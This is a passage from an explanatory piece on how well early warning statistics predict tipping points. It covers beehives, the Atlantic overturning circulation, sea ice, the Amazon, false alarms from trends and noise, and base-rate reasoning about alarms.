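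Proverbio and colleagues tested whether the signals could predict colony collapse, using 2018 measurements from ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives at one site were treated for mites, and five at another site four kilometres away were not. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. The researchers computed the statistics as a beekeeper would have to, starting with 30 days of data and adding new readings as they arrived.

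Variance and autocorrelation often rose, particularly in the infested hives, but they often rose in the healthy hives too. A researcher who looked only at the colonies that died might have taken the rise as confirmation that the warning signals worked.

The team used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well each statistic told the two groups apart. Any warning statistic needs a threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more collapses but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of collapses caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect statistic and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

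The area is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing case scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. With four collapsing hives and six survivors, there are 24 such pairs. If each hive had a single score and the collapsing hive had the higher one in 18 pairs, the area would be 0.75. Proverbio and colleagues used repeated readings through the season, but the area means the same thing.

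| Trend in hive temperature | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation did about as well as guessing or worse. The only statistic that scored above 0.5 in both sets of data was the mean, which falls as a colony weakens. This fits a transcritical bifurcation, where a declining population is itself a warning sign.

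I would not lean heavily on the ranking, though.

With only ten hives, random scores would typically give an area about 0.2 above or below 0.5, and every number in the table falls within that range. Variance on daily averages, for example, has an area of 0.32, so reading the signal backwards would give 0.68, the best result in the study. But variance on the 20-minute readings has an area of 0.53, so it is probably not a useful signal in either direction. Proverbio and colleagues also urge caution about these figures because there were so few colonies.

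The team used the best statistic, the mean, with the threshold that best separated the two groups. On daily averages, this rule raised an alarm in all five treated hives, which survived, but missed two of the four colonies that collapsed. On the 20-minute readings, it raised an alarm in all ten hives.

Part of the explanation is that hive temperature did not reliably track the number of bees. In some hives the temperature held steady while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the number held steady or grew. Some sudden changes in variance and autocorrelation coincided with people handling the sensors. Every colony also cools and weakens as winter approaches, whether or not it is about to die.

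### Why experiments do better than monitoring

In experiments, researchers choose the cause of the change and apply it slowly in one direction. The Peter Lake researchers also had a model of the lake, which they used to predict which signals would appear and when. In nature, several causes act at once, some in bursts. Proverbio and colleagues suspect that mites, bad weather or food shortages can raise the death rate in a hive too quickly for the theory to apply.

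Experimenters can also measure the right quantity often enough. Algae reproduce within days, and the Michigan teams sampled them daily or every few minutes. Gsell and colleagues had fortnightly or monthly values, and each value can blend several generations of algae. They found no difference in performance between fortnightly and monthly records, but both intervals are long compared with the time algae take to reproduce. Frequent measurement is not enough if the instrument tracks the wrong quantity, as the beehives show.

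Another reason is that most experiments set an easier test. When researchers push a lake until it changes, a signal that is always on will look like a perfect predictor. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested EWSNet only on the communities that went through a transition, they could have reported that it caught about nine in ten. They found its false alarms by also testing it on the 242 other series. Paul Lake guards against this problem to some extent, but it is a single lake that researchers already knew to be stable.

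Most real uses, including any attempt to watch for an AI feedback loop, are more like monitoring than an experiment. There is only one record, with no untouched system for comparison, and nobody applies the pressure at a convenient speed. For hives, Proverbio and colleagues suggest counting the bees directly and more often, and estimating how fast they are dying, rather than relying on better statistics.

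## How well have they worked in the climate system?

Climate scientists cannot run controlled experiments on oceans, so they depend on monitoring, and the statistics did badly on monitoring data from lakes. They do have the advantage of a few records that cover thousands or even millions of years, and they know a good deal from physics about which parts of the climate could tip. Unlike most lake researchers, they have also tried to predict the year of a collapse by extrapolating a rising signal.

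### Shifts in the distant past

Mud on the seabed and snow on an ice sheet build up in layers, and the chemistry of each layer reflects the climate when it formed. Researchers can therefore pick a known shift and check whether the fluctuations slowed down before it. In 2008 Vasilis Dakos and colleagues did this for eight abrupt shifts and found that autocorrelation rose before every one. In one of them, about 34 million years ago, the Earth went from a tropical "greenhouse" climate to one with large ice sheets. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) says that sediment cores from the tropical Pacific give an excellent prediction of that shift.

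Eight out of eight is impressive, but Dakos and colleagues chose records that ended in a shift, so the result gives no rate of false alarms. Most lake experiments have the same limitation. The layers can also mislead, because animals burrowing in the seabed mix the mud and gases diffuse through old snow. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) points out that both processes lower variance and raise autocorrelation. If the rate at which mud or snow piles up changes with the climate, the amount of mixing changes too, which alters the variance and autocorrelation.

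The most dramatic shifts on record gave no such warning. More than twenty times during the last ice age, Greenland warmed by about ten degrees within decades. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen reported that a detailed Greenland ice core showed no rise in variance or autocorrelation, the signs of slowing, before these warmings. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state to the other, in which case there was nothing to detect. The two findings are compatible, since a slow change in conditions could have caused some ancient shifts and noise could have triggered others, but an observer at the time would not have known which kind was coming.

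At least one African climate record shows flickering between states. North and East Africa were much wetter several thousand years ago than they are now. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* examines the end of that wet phase, roughly 5,900 years ago, and of an older one about 379,000 years ago. In both cases, extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years began to recur fairly regularly more than a thousand years before the final change. That is a long lead time, but according to the study, the tipping itself can't be dated precisely from such a record.

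### Turning sea temperatures into a date

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps keep the currents flowing because it makes the water denser, which helps it sink. If rain and melting ice dilute the northern water, less of it sinks, the currents bring less salt north, and the water gets fresher still. A collapse of the AMOC would cool the North Atlantic region and shift rainfall patterns around the world.

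In July 2023, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, by Peter Ditlevsen, of the ice-core study, and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, estimated when the circulation might collapse. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, which is far too short a record, so the Ditlevsens used a proxy. They took monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland whose temperature depends partly on how much heat the currents deliver. They removed the seasonal cycle and then subtracted twice the global average warming of the sea surface, because they judged that factors other than the currents make this region warm about twice as fast as the average.

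They then slid a window of about 50 years along the record. Both variance and autocorrelation were above their normal range in all windows centred on 1970 or later.

To estimate a date from the signal, they assumed that the system was approaching a fold bifurcation at a steady pace, in which case k² falls to zero in a straight line. They calculated k² for each window from the variance and autocorrelation, and fitted a line to it. In the best fit, k² was constant until 1924 and then declined at a rate that would bring it to zero 133 years later, in 2057.

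The measurements cover roughly the first half of the fall in k² along that line, and the rest is extrapolation. At the start, k was about 3.1 per year, meaning that about a third of a disturbance remained after four months. The last window ended in 2020 and was centred on 1995, when k on the fitted line was about 2.1.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's second method fitted the equation for a fold directly to the temperatures, without windows, and gave a date of 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and estimated the date from each. The middle 95% of these estimates ran from 2037 to 2109. An earlier draft gave a range of 2034 to 2128, and the first journal version gave 2025 to 2095 before a correction.

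Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen predicted "with high confidence" that the Atlantic overturning circulation could tip as soon as mid-century, if their model was approximately right. They acknowledged that other mechanisms might be at work and that the collapse might be only partial. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had called a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen replied that the climate models behind that assessment tend to make the circulation too stable.

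### What happens to the date when the assumptions change

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on a simulated system that cannot tip. The system had a downward trend, and its random jolts gradually became more persistent. The method that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred gave a date for the collapse in all 10,000 simulated records. A simpler method, which extrapolates autocorrelation, correctly gave no date in only about a quarter of cases. A third method corrects for persistent jolts, but it still gave a date about half the time. This is because when k isn't changing, the estimated slope has about an even chance of pointing down, and any downward line eventually reaches zero.

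The forecast also depends on conditions moving toward the threshold at a steady pace. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen defended this assumption because the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen nearly linearly since industrialisation. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this trend would continue only under an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing use of fossil fuels. The pace was probably uneven in the past too, since air pollution probably held back some of the weakening in recent decades.

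The temperature record also has gaps. Few ships took measurements in the nineteenth century, and the compilers of each dataset fill in the missing areas differently. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, this procedure pulls poorly observed areas toward their average, which damps the early fluctuations. As coverage improves, the variance rises whether or not the ocean has changed. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared several datasets and found that variance rose over the whole period only in this one. When they repeated the calculation with another standard dataset, the estimated date of collapse moved from the 2000s into the 3000s.

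The estimated date of collapse also depends on the choice of proxy. With one widely used alternative, the difference in temperature between the northern and southern Atlantic, some of the estimated dates fell after the year 4700 and others were infinitely far away, meaning no collapse. The subpolar gyre may also have its own tipping point, so slower recovery there might warn of a different event.

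In April 2026, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, by Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, showed that the equation Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used has a tipping point for every setting of its parameters. Fitting it to data can therefore estimate when a collapse would happen, but not whether one will. Morr and colleagues added one term, which allows the equation to describe either a collapse or a smooth, reversible weakening. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well, and it projected continued weakening without a collapse. They then generated 1,000 artificial records from the smooth version, which has no collapse, and applied the original method to them. The method still produced collapse dates clustered around the middle of this century, similar to the published date.

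They also used simulated records with known collapse dates to check whether the 95% range contained the true date 95% of the time. In one difficult case, with a collapse in the year 3924, the original code's range never contained the true date, and a repaired version's did 45% of the time. A less extreme case is perhaps more damaging, because with a true collapse in 2174, about 15% of the simulations produced a range as early as the published one or earlier.

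Some of the problems were data-handling errors. The original calculation skipped a step in weighting grid cells by their area and included cells covered by sea ice. After Morr and colleagues corrected both errors, the proxy no longer passed the original test for increased variance and autocorrelation.

The table shows how much the estimate changes. The "penalty" is a term in the original calculation that discouraged low values of one parameter, and those low values would have put the collapse much later.

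| Change to the calculation | Estimated year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Subtract global warming once, not twice (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen) | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Replace the penalty with a weaker assumption (Morr and colleagues) | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Drop the penalty (Morr and colleagues) | not given | 2042–2834 |
| Allow smooth weakening (Morr and colleagues) | no collapse | none |

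The second row comes from the original paper, which argued that subtracting twice the global warming matched direct measurements best. Morr and colleagues found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed about as fast as the global average, which favours subtracting global warming only once.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a predicted tipping date. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that even a trend that fits very well over a long period may not continue to a tipping point. They also describe a case in which a predicted date would be wrong for a different reason. When a slow system, such as an ice sheet, tips and pushes a faster one, such as an ocean current, the warning for the faster system may appear only once the slow one is already tipping, however long people have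 been watching.

### Is the Atlantic circulation slowing its recovery at all?

Critics of the predicted collapse date do not necessarily reject the early warning signals. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both critiques, reported such signals for the circulation in 2021. Ben-Yami and colleagues say that an analysis that used several proxies and accounted for uncertainty in the data still found a significant decline in the recovery rate. Morr and colleagues do not dispute that the circulation may have become less stable or that it could collapse.

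Recent evidence is mixed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds slowing recovery in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and detailed climate models. The two match only when warming in the models exceeds the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the real Atlantic circulation is less stable than the simulated one. A comment in *Nature*, *Atlantic circulation could be more resilient to global warming than was thought* (2025), reports an analysis that found total collapse unlikely this century. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic recorded in bivalves* (2025) uses the shells of long-lived clams to identify a recent loss of stability and an earlier one in the early twentieth century, which was not followed by a collapse of the circulation.

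The collapse of the Atlantic circulation might not resemble a fold. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) presents a simple model in which sinking stops in one region and later in another, with several tipping points that don't follow the standard equation. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) adds that if the climate has many alternative states and not just one, a loss of stability may be of little help in predicting what comes next.

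Simulated collapses offer a cleaner test because researchers can see how they end. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to a simulated North Atlantic and got up to 250 years of warning. This required about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the real proxy record is about 150 years long. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the usual statistics in their simulated collapse depended on the time period they analysed.

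They prefer a signal from the physics of the circulation: the amount of fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. They think reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the circulation is on its way to tipping. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, describe another physical sign. In a high-resolution simulation, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have observed a northward drift there since 1993, but not a jump. These signs do not depend on subtle changes in fluctuations, but they need the same scrutiny. Rietkerk and colleagues ask how often the fresh-water signal would appear in a similar climate that was not going to tip.

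### Arctic sea ice, and signals without a tipping point

Arctic summer sea ice has shrunk roughly in line with global temperature, and Rietkerk and colleagues cite its decline as an example of a reversible loss. Arctic sea ice once looked like a strong candidate for tipping because melting exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight than bright ice and so encourages more melting.

Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman used this to construct a false alarm. In *False alarms* (2015), they simulated warming in a simple climate model in which the ice disappears smoothly, without a bifurcation or accelerating retreat, but the autocorrelation of the summer ice area still rose.

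The cause was a change in how much heat the surface can store. A thin layer of ice warms and cools quickly, but open water mixes heat down through tens of metres, so a warm or cold spell has a much longer effect. As water replaced ice, the system's memory grew, even though the feedbacks that return it to equilibrium had not weakened.

If the heat capacity of the surface doubles, the same restoring flow of heat takes twice as long to undo a disturbance, so k falls from, say, 1 to 0.5, and autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The same gust of warm air changes the temperature by half as much, so s falls from 1 to 0.5, and the variance s²/(2k) falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Wagner and Eisenman also found that variance fell. In their case, monitoring autocorrelation alone would have raised an alarm, but requiring both statistics to rise would not have.

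Requiring both variance and autocorrelation to rise doesn't always prevent false alarms. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic circulation twice with a slowly increasing flow of fresh water. The circulation tipped in the run with a strong salt feedback and declined smoothly and reversibly in the run with a weak one. Variance, autocorrelation and a corrected estimate of the recovery rate rose significantly in both runs.

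To show what this means for a single record, they work through an invented example. Autocorrelation or a similar statistic has risen with a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time in a system whose stability never changed. This doesn't make the system more than 95% likely to be approaching a tipping point, because a smooth decline in stability can also raise the statistic. In their simplified setup, the model with a tipping point produced a tau of about 0.3 roughly a fifth as often (0.191 times) as the model with smooth decline. If experts already thought smooth decline twice as likely, the odds of an approaching tipping point are 0.191 × 0.5, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of just under 9%.

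Rietkerk and colleagues stress that the numbers are hypothetical and that no conclusions about the real Atlantic follow from them. A stronger trend could have shifted the odds in the other direction. The calculation still shows that the answer can depend heavily on what the observer believed before looking at the fluctuations.

### The Amazon, seen through changing instruments

Trees in the Amazon return much of the rain to the air, and it falls again further west. Losing forest therefore reduces rainfall, which can cause more forest loss. If the forest is nearing a tipping point, it should take longer to recover from droughts and other shocks.

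Satellites can check this by measuring microwaves given off by the ground, which reveal how much water the vegetation above holds. With these data, Chris Boulton, Timothy Lenton and Niklas Boers reported in 2022 that autocorrelation had risen since the early 2000s across more than three quarters of the Amazon rainforest. The rise was faster in drier areas and closer to human activity, where a stressed forest would be expected to struggle, and this pattern is harder to dismiss than the overall rise. An October 2025 review in *Nature Geoscience*, summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative (2025), lists the Amazon among four parts of the Earth system whose stability appears to have declined in recent decades.

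The dispute is about the satellite records. No single satellite covers the decades studied, so researchers combine records from several, and Ben-Yami and colleagues warn that differences in signal quality between satellites can raise autocorrelation artificially. Suppose that the forest's true fluctuations have a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and that an old satellite adds random errors that also have a variance of 1. The errors are unrelated from one measurement to the next, so the measured autocorrelation is only 0.8/2, or 0.4. If a better satellite cuts the error variance to 0.25, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.8/1.25, or 0.64. The forest would then seem to recover much more slowly than before, even though it had not changed.

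In this example the measured variance drops from 2 to 1.25, so an analyst could notice that variance did not rise along with autocorrelation. Rietkerk and colleagues found the same mismatch when they averaged a growing number of pure-noise series, where autocorrelation rose significantly but variance did not. They list VODCA, a merged satellite record of vegetation, among the products whose observations became more plentiful and generally more accurate over time.

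The size of the area showing warning signals is less informative than it seems, because neighbouring places are not independent tests. Neighbouring patches of forest, for example, go through the same droughts. In a climate simulation that included the Samalas eruption of 1257, Rietkerk and colleagues found significant rises in autocorrelation over 20% of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24%. If places were independent, about 5% of the surface would show a significant rise in each by chance. After the researchers accounted for the dependence between places, the result was no longer significant.

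The evidence for Greenland has a similar problem. Boers and Martin Rypdal argued in 2021 that the western part of the ice sheet was close to a tipping point, based on melt rates from three ice cores. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that three cores may not represent the whole sheet. Melt layers also form only when the temperature rises above freezing, so the cores capture none of the variation below that point. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated this by recording random noise with a rising trend only when it was above a cut-off. Variance, autocorrelation and the corrected recovery estimate all rose significantly.

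None of this proves that the Amazon or Greenland is stable. For the Amazon, the most useful next step is probably to repeat the analysis with data from one satellite at a time and check whether the drier and more disturbed areas still stand out.

### No outcome yet

The sceptics have shown that these methods can predict a date for a collapse when none is coming, but nobody can yet show that the warnings are false. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that recent observations contain no abrupt transition in any of the large systems under discussion. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* notes that researchers cannot validate a model's prediction of a tipping point until it has occurred.

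That leaves tests on ancient shifts, whose outcomes the researchers knew in advance, and on simulations, which may be too stable or otherwise unlike the real climate. Researchers are still working on the simulation tests. In *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, presented at a conference in May 2026, Christiansen and Yang described trials of the classical statistics in climate models with known tipping points. They still called the statistics' reliability in the climate system an open question.

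The forecast for the Atlantic will take a long time to test. The corrected range begins in 2037, so a circulation still running in 2050 would not contradict it. On the wider range that Morr and colleagues calculated, a circulation still running in 2800 would also be consistent with the forecast.

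## Why do they raise false alarms and miss real transitions?

Most false alarms and misses come from a few mechanisms that recur in lakes, climate records and simulations. Most of these have a remedy, but it usually requires a longer record or a better model of the system than the observer has.

### Trends that look like slowing

An exponential growth curve has no tipping point, but it can set off both of the usual signals. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple curves of growth and decay, none of which can tip. Each ran for 10,000 steps, once with noise of constant size and once with noise proportional to the value. They then computed the statistics in windows of 500 steps. Variance and autocorrelation rose together in 11 of the 24 cases. With constant noise, these included exponential, quadratic and logistic growth.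 (Logistic growth eventually levels off, but their curve stopped soon after its steepest point.)

The false alarms arise because the exponential curve climbs within each window, by about 0.019 in the first and 0.049 in the last, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.01. As the slope steepens, the values in a window scatter more widely around their average, and neighbouring values become more alike because they lie on the same part of the slope. The autocorrelation rises from about 0.23 in the first window to 0.66 in the last, although the noise itself is uncorrelated. A straight line gave no false warning because its slope never changes.

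Subtracting each window's average did not prevent the false warnings, because it left the slope in place. Jäger and Füllsack tried three ways of removing the trend, and each eliminated every false warning. They also found that both statistics rose in the raw record of global surface temperature but stopped rising once the trend was removed.

Detrending is therefore essential, but nobody has shown that it is harmless. Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether it can erase real signals, and note that researchers rarely publish studies that find no signal. O'Brien and colleagues found that no single way of removing trends and seasons suited all five of their detection methods. They also warn that removing the seasonal cycle can create a signal when the values stay close to zero for long periods. They could compare the options because they knew which lakes had tipped, but a forecaster with a single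 unfinished record cannot make that comparison.

### Noise that changes

Detrending does nothing about changes in the jolts themselves. Stronger jolts raise the variance, and a careful observer might guard against this by requiring autocorrelation to rise as well. That safeguard fails if the jolts also become more persistent. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, analysed a system whose disturbances take time to fade, as a drought does. Suppose that the system recovers at rate k, that each disturbance fades at rate q, and that the observer measures once per time unit. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then

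(k exp(−q) − q exp(−k)) / (k − q)

or (1 + k) exp(−k) when the two rates are equal. Swapping k and q leaves the result unchanged, and the same is true of the variance. If the disturbances fade at rate 2 and the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.5, the autocorrelation rises from 0.41 to 0.76 and the variance grows more than sixfold. If the recovery rate stays at 2 and the disturbances start to fade at 0.5 instead of 2, the autocorrelation and variance rise by exactly the same amounts. Changes in the noise can also hide a real loss of stability. If the jolts become weaker or shorter while recovery slows, both statistics can stay level.

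Morr and Boers propose estimating the recovery rate, k, directly by fitting the model to the autocorrelation at several delays, or to the relative strength of slow and fast swings. They tested this on 5,000 random settings in which the noise drifted. For each setting, they simulated one record with a falling recovery rate and one with a constant rate. When the records ran right up to the threshold, the new estimates separated the two kinds almost perfectly, while variance and autocorrelation did worst. Longer records hardly improved variance or autocorrelation. When the records stopped 60% of the way to the threshold, every method did worse.

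The method needs a lot of data. The main test used 14,000 points per record, in 20 windows of 700. The observer must also assume, as climate scientists often do, that disturbances fade faster than the system recovers, because otherwise the observer can't tell from the data which rate is which. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend a simpler check, which is to compare the rise in variance with an independent record of the disturbances, such as rainfall. If rainfall has become equally erratic, the lake or forest may be as stable as before.

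### Slowing down without a tipping point

Even a correct finding that recovery has slowed does not show that a tipping point lies ahead. In the sea-ice model, for example, recovery slowed because open water stores more heat. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, demonstrated the problem with a standard model of grazing:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

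Here V is the amount of vegetation, c is the grazing pressure, and K is the most vegetation the land could support without grazers. As grazing increases, the vegetation collapses suddenly if K is 10, falls steeply but continuously if K is 5.2, and declines gently if K is 2. Variance and autocorrelation rise in all three cases, though less steeply when K is 2.

Without grazing, the recovery rate in the equation is 1 in each version. In the gentle version it falls to 0.5 when c reaches 1, then rises again. In the sudden version it falls past 0.5 to zero. An observer who has seen the recovery rate halve and the variance double cannot tell from that evidence which of the two is happening.

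Kéfi and colleagues conclude that the signals don't show what kind of change is coming or when. They still consider slowing useful as a general sign that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. They also suggest that the level of the variable can be more informative than its fluctuations. A population heading for a transcritical bifurcation shrinks toward zero, while a system about to start cycling shows oscillations that die away. But before a sudden collapse, the level usually provides little warning.

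Some systems can set off the signals without any change in their underlying recovery rates. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, trace this to interactions in which one part of a system strongly affects another but is hardly affected in return. For example, suppose two variables, A and B, each recover at rate 1 and receive independent jolts of strength 1. If A has no influence on B, then B has a variance of 0.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.37. If A instead pushes B with a strength of 4, each jolt to A also drives B away from its resting level before both settle down. B's variance rises to 4.5 and its autocorrelation to 0.69, as if the system were close to a tipping point, but both recovery rates are still 1.

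Troude and colleagues argue that such interactions are the norm in nature and society, and that they make systems look closer to a tipping point than they are. They found these interactions in recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, and they offer a method for identifying the direction in which disturbances are amplified. The method requires simultaneous records of several interacting parts, so it doesn't help an observer who has only one time series.

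### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers who test warning signals on history usually choose records that end in a collapse. This can make a useless signal look predictive, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated a population under constant conditions, so its stability never changed and it could collapse only by chance. When they analysed the runs that did collapse as a researcher would analyse historical records, the scores for a rising trend in the warning statistics were inflated.

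Chance collapses inflate the warning signals because the population has to stray far from its resting state before it collapses. This usually takes a series of unlucky shocks in one direction, and the pull back toward the resting state weakens as the population nears the threshold for collapse. Values that drift in one direction are spread out and resemble their neighbours, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. Runs that don't collapse also have excursions, but these can fall anywhere in the record, and the population recovers. In a collapsed run, the largest excursion always comes at the end, where it looks like a rising trend.

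The title refers to a mistake in court, where a prosecutor may show that the evidence is very likely if the defendant is guilty, and then treat guilt as equally likely given the evidence. Similarly, even if a high proportion of collapsed systems showed a signal, a forecaster cannot infer from that how often a signal is followed by a collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments where possible. Otherwise they suggest fitting two models to the data, one with constant conditions and one with deteriorating conditions, and comparing how well they explain it. According to Boettiger and colleagues, this comparison detected approaching transitions better than trends in summary statistics did, across several real and simulated ecological records. Boettiger and Hastings's *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that common indicators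 can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that a model-based indicator reduces them. But the result depends on which models are compared. For example, the equation used to forecast the Atlantic collapse could not describe a system without a tipping point.

### Transitions that give no warning

Sudden shocks are the simplest cause of a missed transition. Boettiger and colleagues mention lakes where an invasive water plant alternates between abundance and scarcity because regular floods disrupt the balance between the plant and the weevils that eat it. The plant's fluctuations could not be used to predict a flood, but a river gauge upstream might be. Monitoring the outside cause works only if someone has identified it. They also cite a proposal that climate change had already put ecosystems under near-critical stress when a meteor struck and caused a mass extinction.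 A warning signal might have appeared beforehand, but it would not have predicted the meteor.

Random noise can also push a system into a new state while its stability stays the same. The average wait for such a jump grows exponentially with the depth of the bowl divided by the square of the noise strength. If the exponent is 8, doubling the noise strength reduces it to 2, makes the average wait about 400 times shorter, and quadruples the variance. An observer might mistake the higher variance for slowing recovery, but would still be right that a transition has become more likely.

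*No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that a shift driven by chance alone must happen quickly, so any warning is equally brief. "Quickly" is relative to the system's own pace, so a shift in an ice sheet might still leave people plenty of time. For a fast system, the practical response is to estimate and reduce the odds of a shift rather than try to predict its date.

When conditions change quickly, the warning is shorter, even if the system is approaching an ordinary bifurcation. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured this in a metre-long duct with air flowing past an electrically heated wire mesh. Heat and sound in the duct reinforce each other, and at about 600 watts they produce loud, self-sustaining oscillations. The researchers raised the voltage at different speeds and timed the interval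 between the first warning and the oscillations.

Autocorrelation gave a warning well ahead at every speed, but variance rose only as the oscillations began. The warning time scaled roughly as the speed to the power −0.76, so a tenfold faster change left about a sixth of the time. Faster changes also carried the system further past the threshold before it reacted. In one of the faster runs, the oscillations began about 470 watts late. A more sensitive alarm threshold would give some extra warning time but cause more false alarms. If the speed of change itself causes the transition, there may be no slowing to detect.

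An observer can also miss a transition by watching the wrong variable. In the model of young fish, adult fish and predators from *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013), only the number of young fish gave a warning. Choosing the right variable requires detailed knowledge of the approaching bifurcation, which researchers often gain only after the collapse. Tracking many variables at once partly solves this problem, and in the nine-lake study it did slightly better than tracking one.

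Transitions can also be missed when measurements are taken at the wrong scale. Boettiger and colleagues describe models of dry landscapes in which each patch of vegetation helps its neighbours. If rainfall passes a certain level, a local die-off spreads from patch to patch until the whole landscape has changed. Each patch can still be far from its own threshold when the spread begins, so measurements of recovery within a patch would show nothing unusual.

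### How much an alarm should change anyone's mind

The value of an alarm depends on how common transitions are, as well as on how often the signal is right. The best all-round indicator in the nine-lake study, applied to monthly data, caught 62% of transitions but also raised an alarm for 51% of the other series. If 100 of every 1,000 time series were heading for a transition, it would flag 62 of those 100 and 459 of the other 900. Only 62 of the 521 alarms would be correct, so an alarm would raise the probability of a transition from 10% to about 12%.

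The table repeats the calculation for other signals, including two invented ones that are much better than any in the lake study. The last column gives the probability of a transition when the signal gives no warning.

| Signal | Transitions caught | False alarms among the rest | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best lake indicator, monthly data | 62% | 51% | 12% | 8% |
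| Best lake indicator, yearly data | 70% | 48% | 14% | 6% |
| EWSNet without rescaling, monthly data | 92% | 80% | 11% | 4% |
| Invented, good | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Invented, excellent | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1% |

Even for the good hypothetical signal, half of all alarms are false. If only one series in 100 were heading for a transition, about 92% of its alarms would be false. Reducing false alarms matters most when transitions are rare, because there are then so many stable series that can trigger them. For EWSNet, the neural network that gave warnings for most lakes, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in using it where missing a transition would do more harm than acting unnecessarily.

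Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017) calculates that if an effect has a 50% chance of being real before the test, a result at the usual 5% threshold has a 26% chance of being a false positive. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, that chance rises to 76%.

Combining several weak signals helps less than one might hope. About 11 indicators as good as the best monthly one would all have to raise an alarm, with independent errors, to provide as much evidence as one alarm from the good hypothetical signal. Variance and autocorrelation computed from the same series do not have independent errors, because one unusual stretch of data can raise both.

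A weak signal can still be useful if it changes a decision. Suppose a precaution would fully prevent the harm from a transition. With a 10% chance of a transition, the precaution is worthwhile on average if the harm is more than 10 times its cost. That threshold falls to about 8 times after an alarm from the monthly lake indicator and rises to about 13 times after silence. The indicator therefore changes the decision only if the harm is between about 8 and 13 times the cost. For the good invented signal, the range is 2 to 82 times.

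## Have they worked for epidemics and markets?

Epidemics resemble a self-amplifying loop more closely than lakes or ocean currents do, because each case can cause more cases. They also have a known threshold, and researchers can estimate how close a disease is to it, so they can check any warning independently. Markets contain similar loops, such as when rising share prices attract buyers who push prices higher. But a market's threshold is harder to locate, and some researchers doubt that markets have one.

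### Why outbreaks grow before an epidemic starts

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. When R is above 1, cases multiply by themselves. When R is below 1, the disease dies out locally, but travellers keep bringing it back, and each imported case starts a short chain. The first case infects R people on average, they infect R² between them, and so on. Counting the imported case, the average outbreak has

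1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

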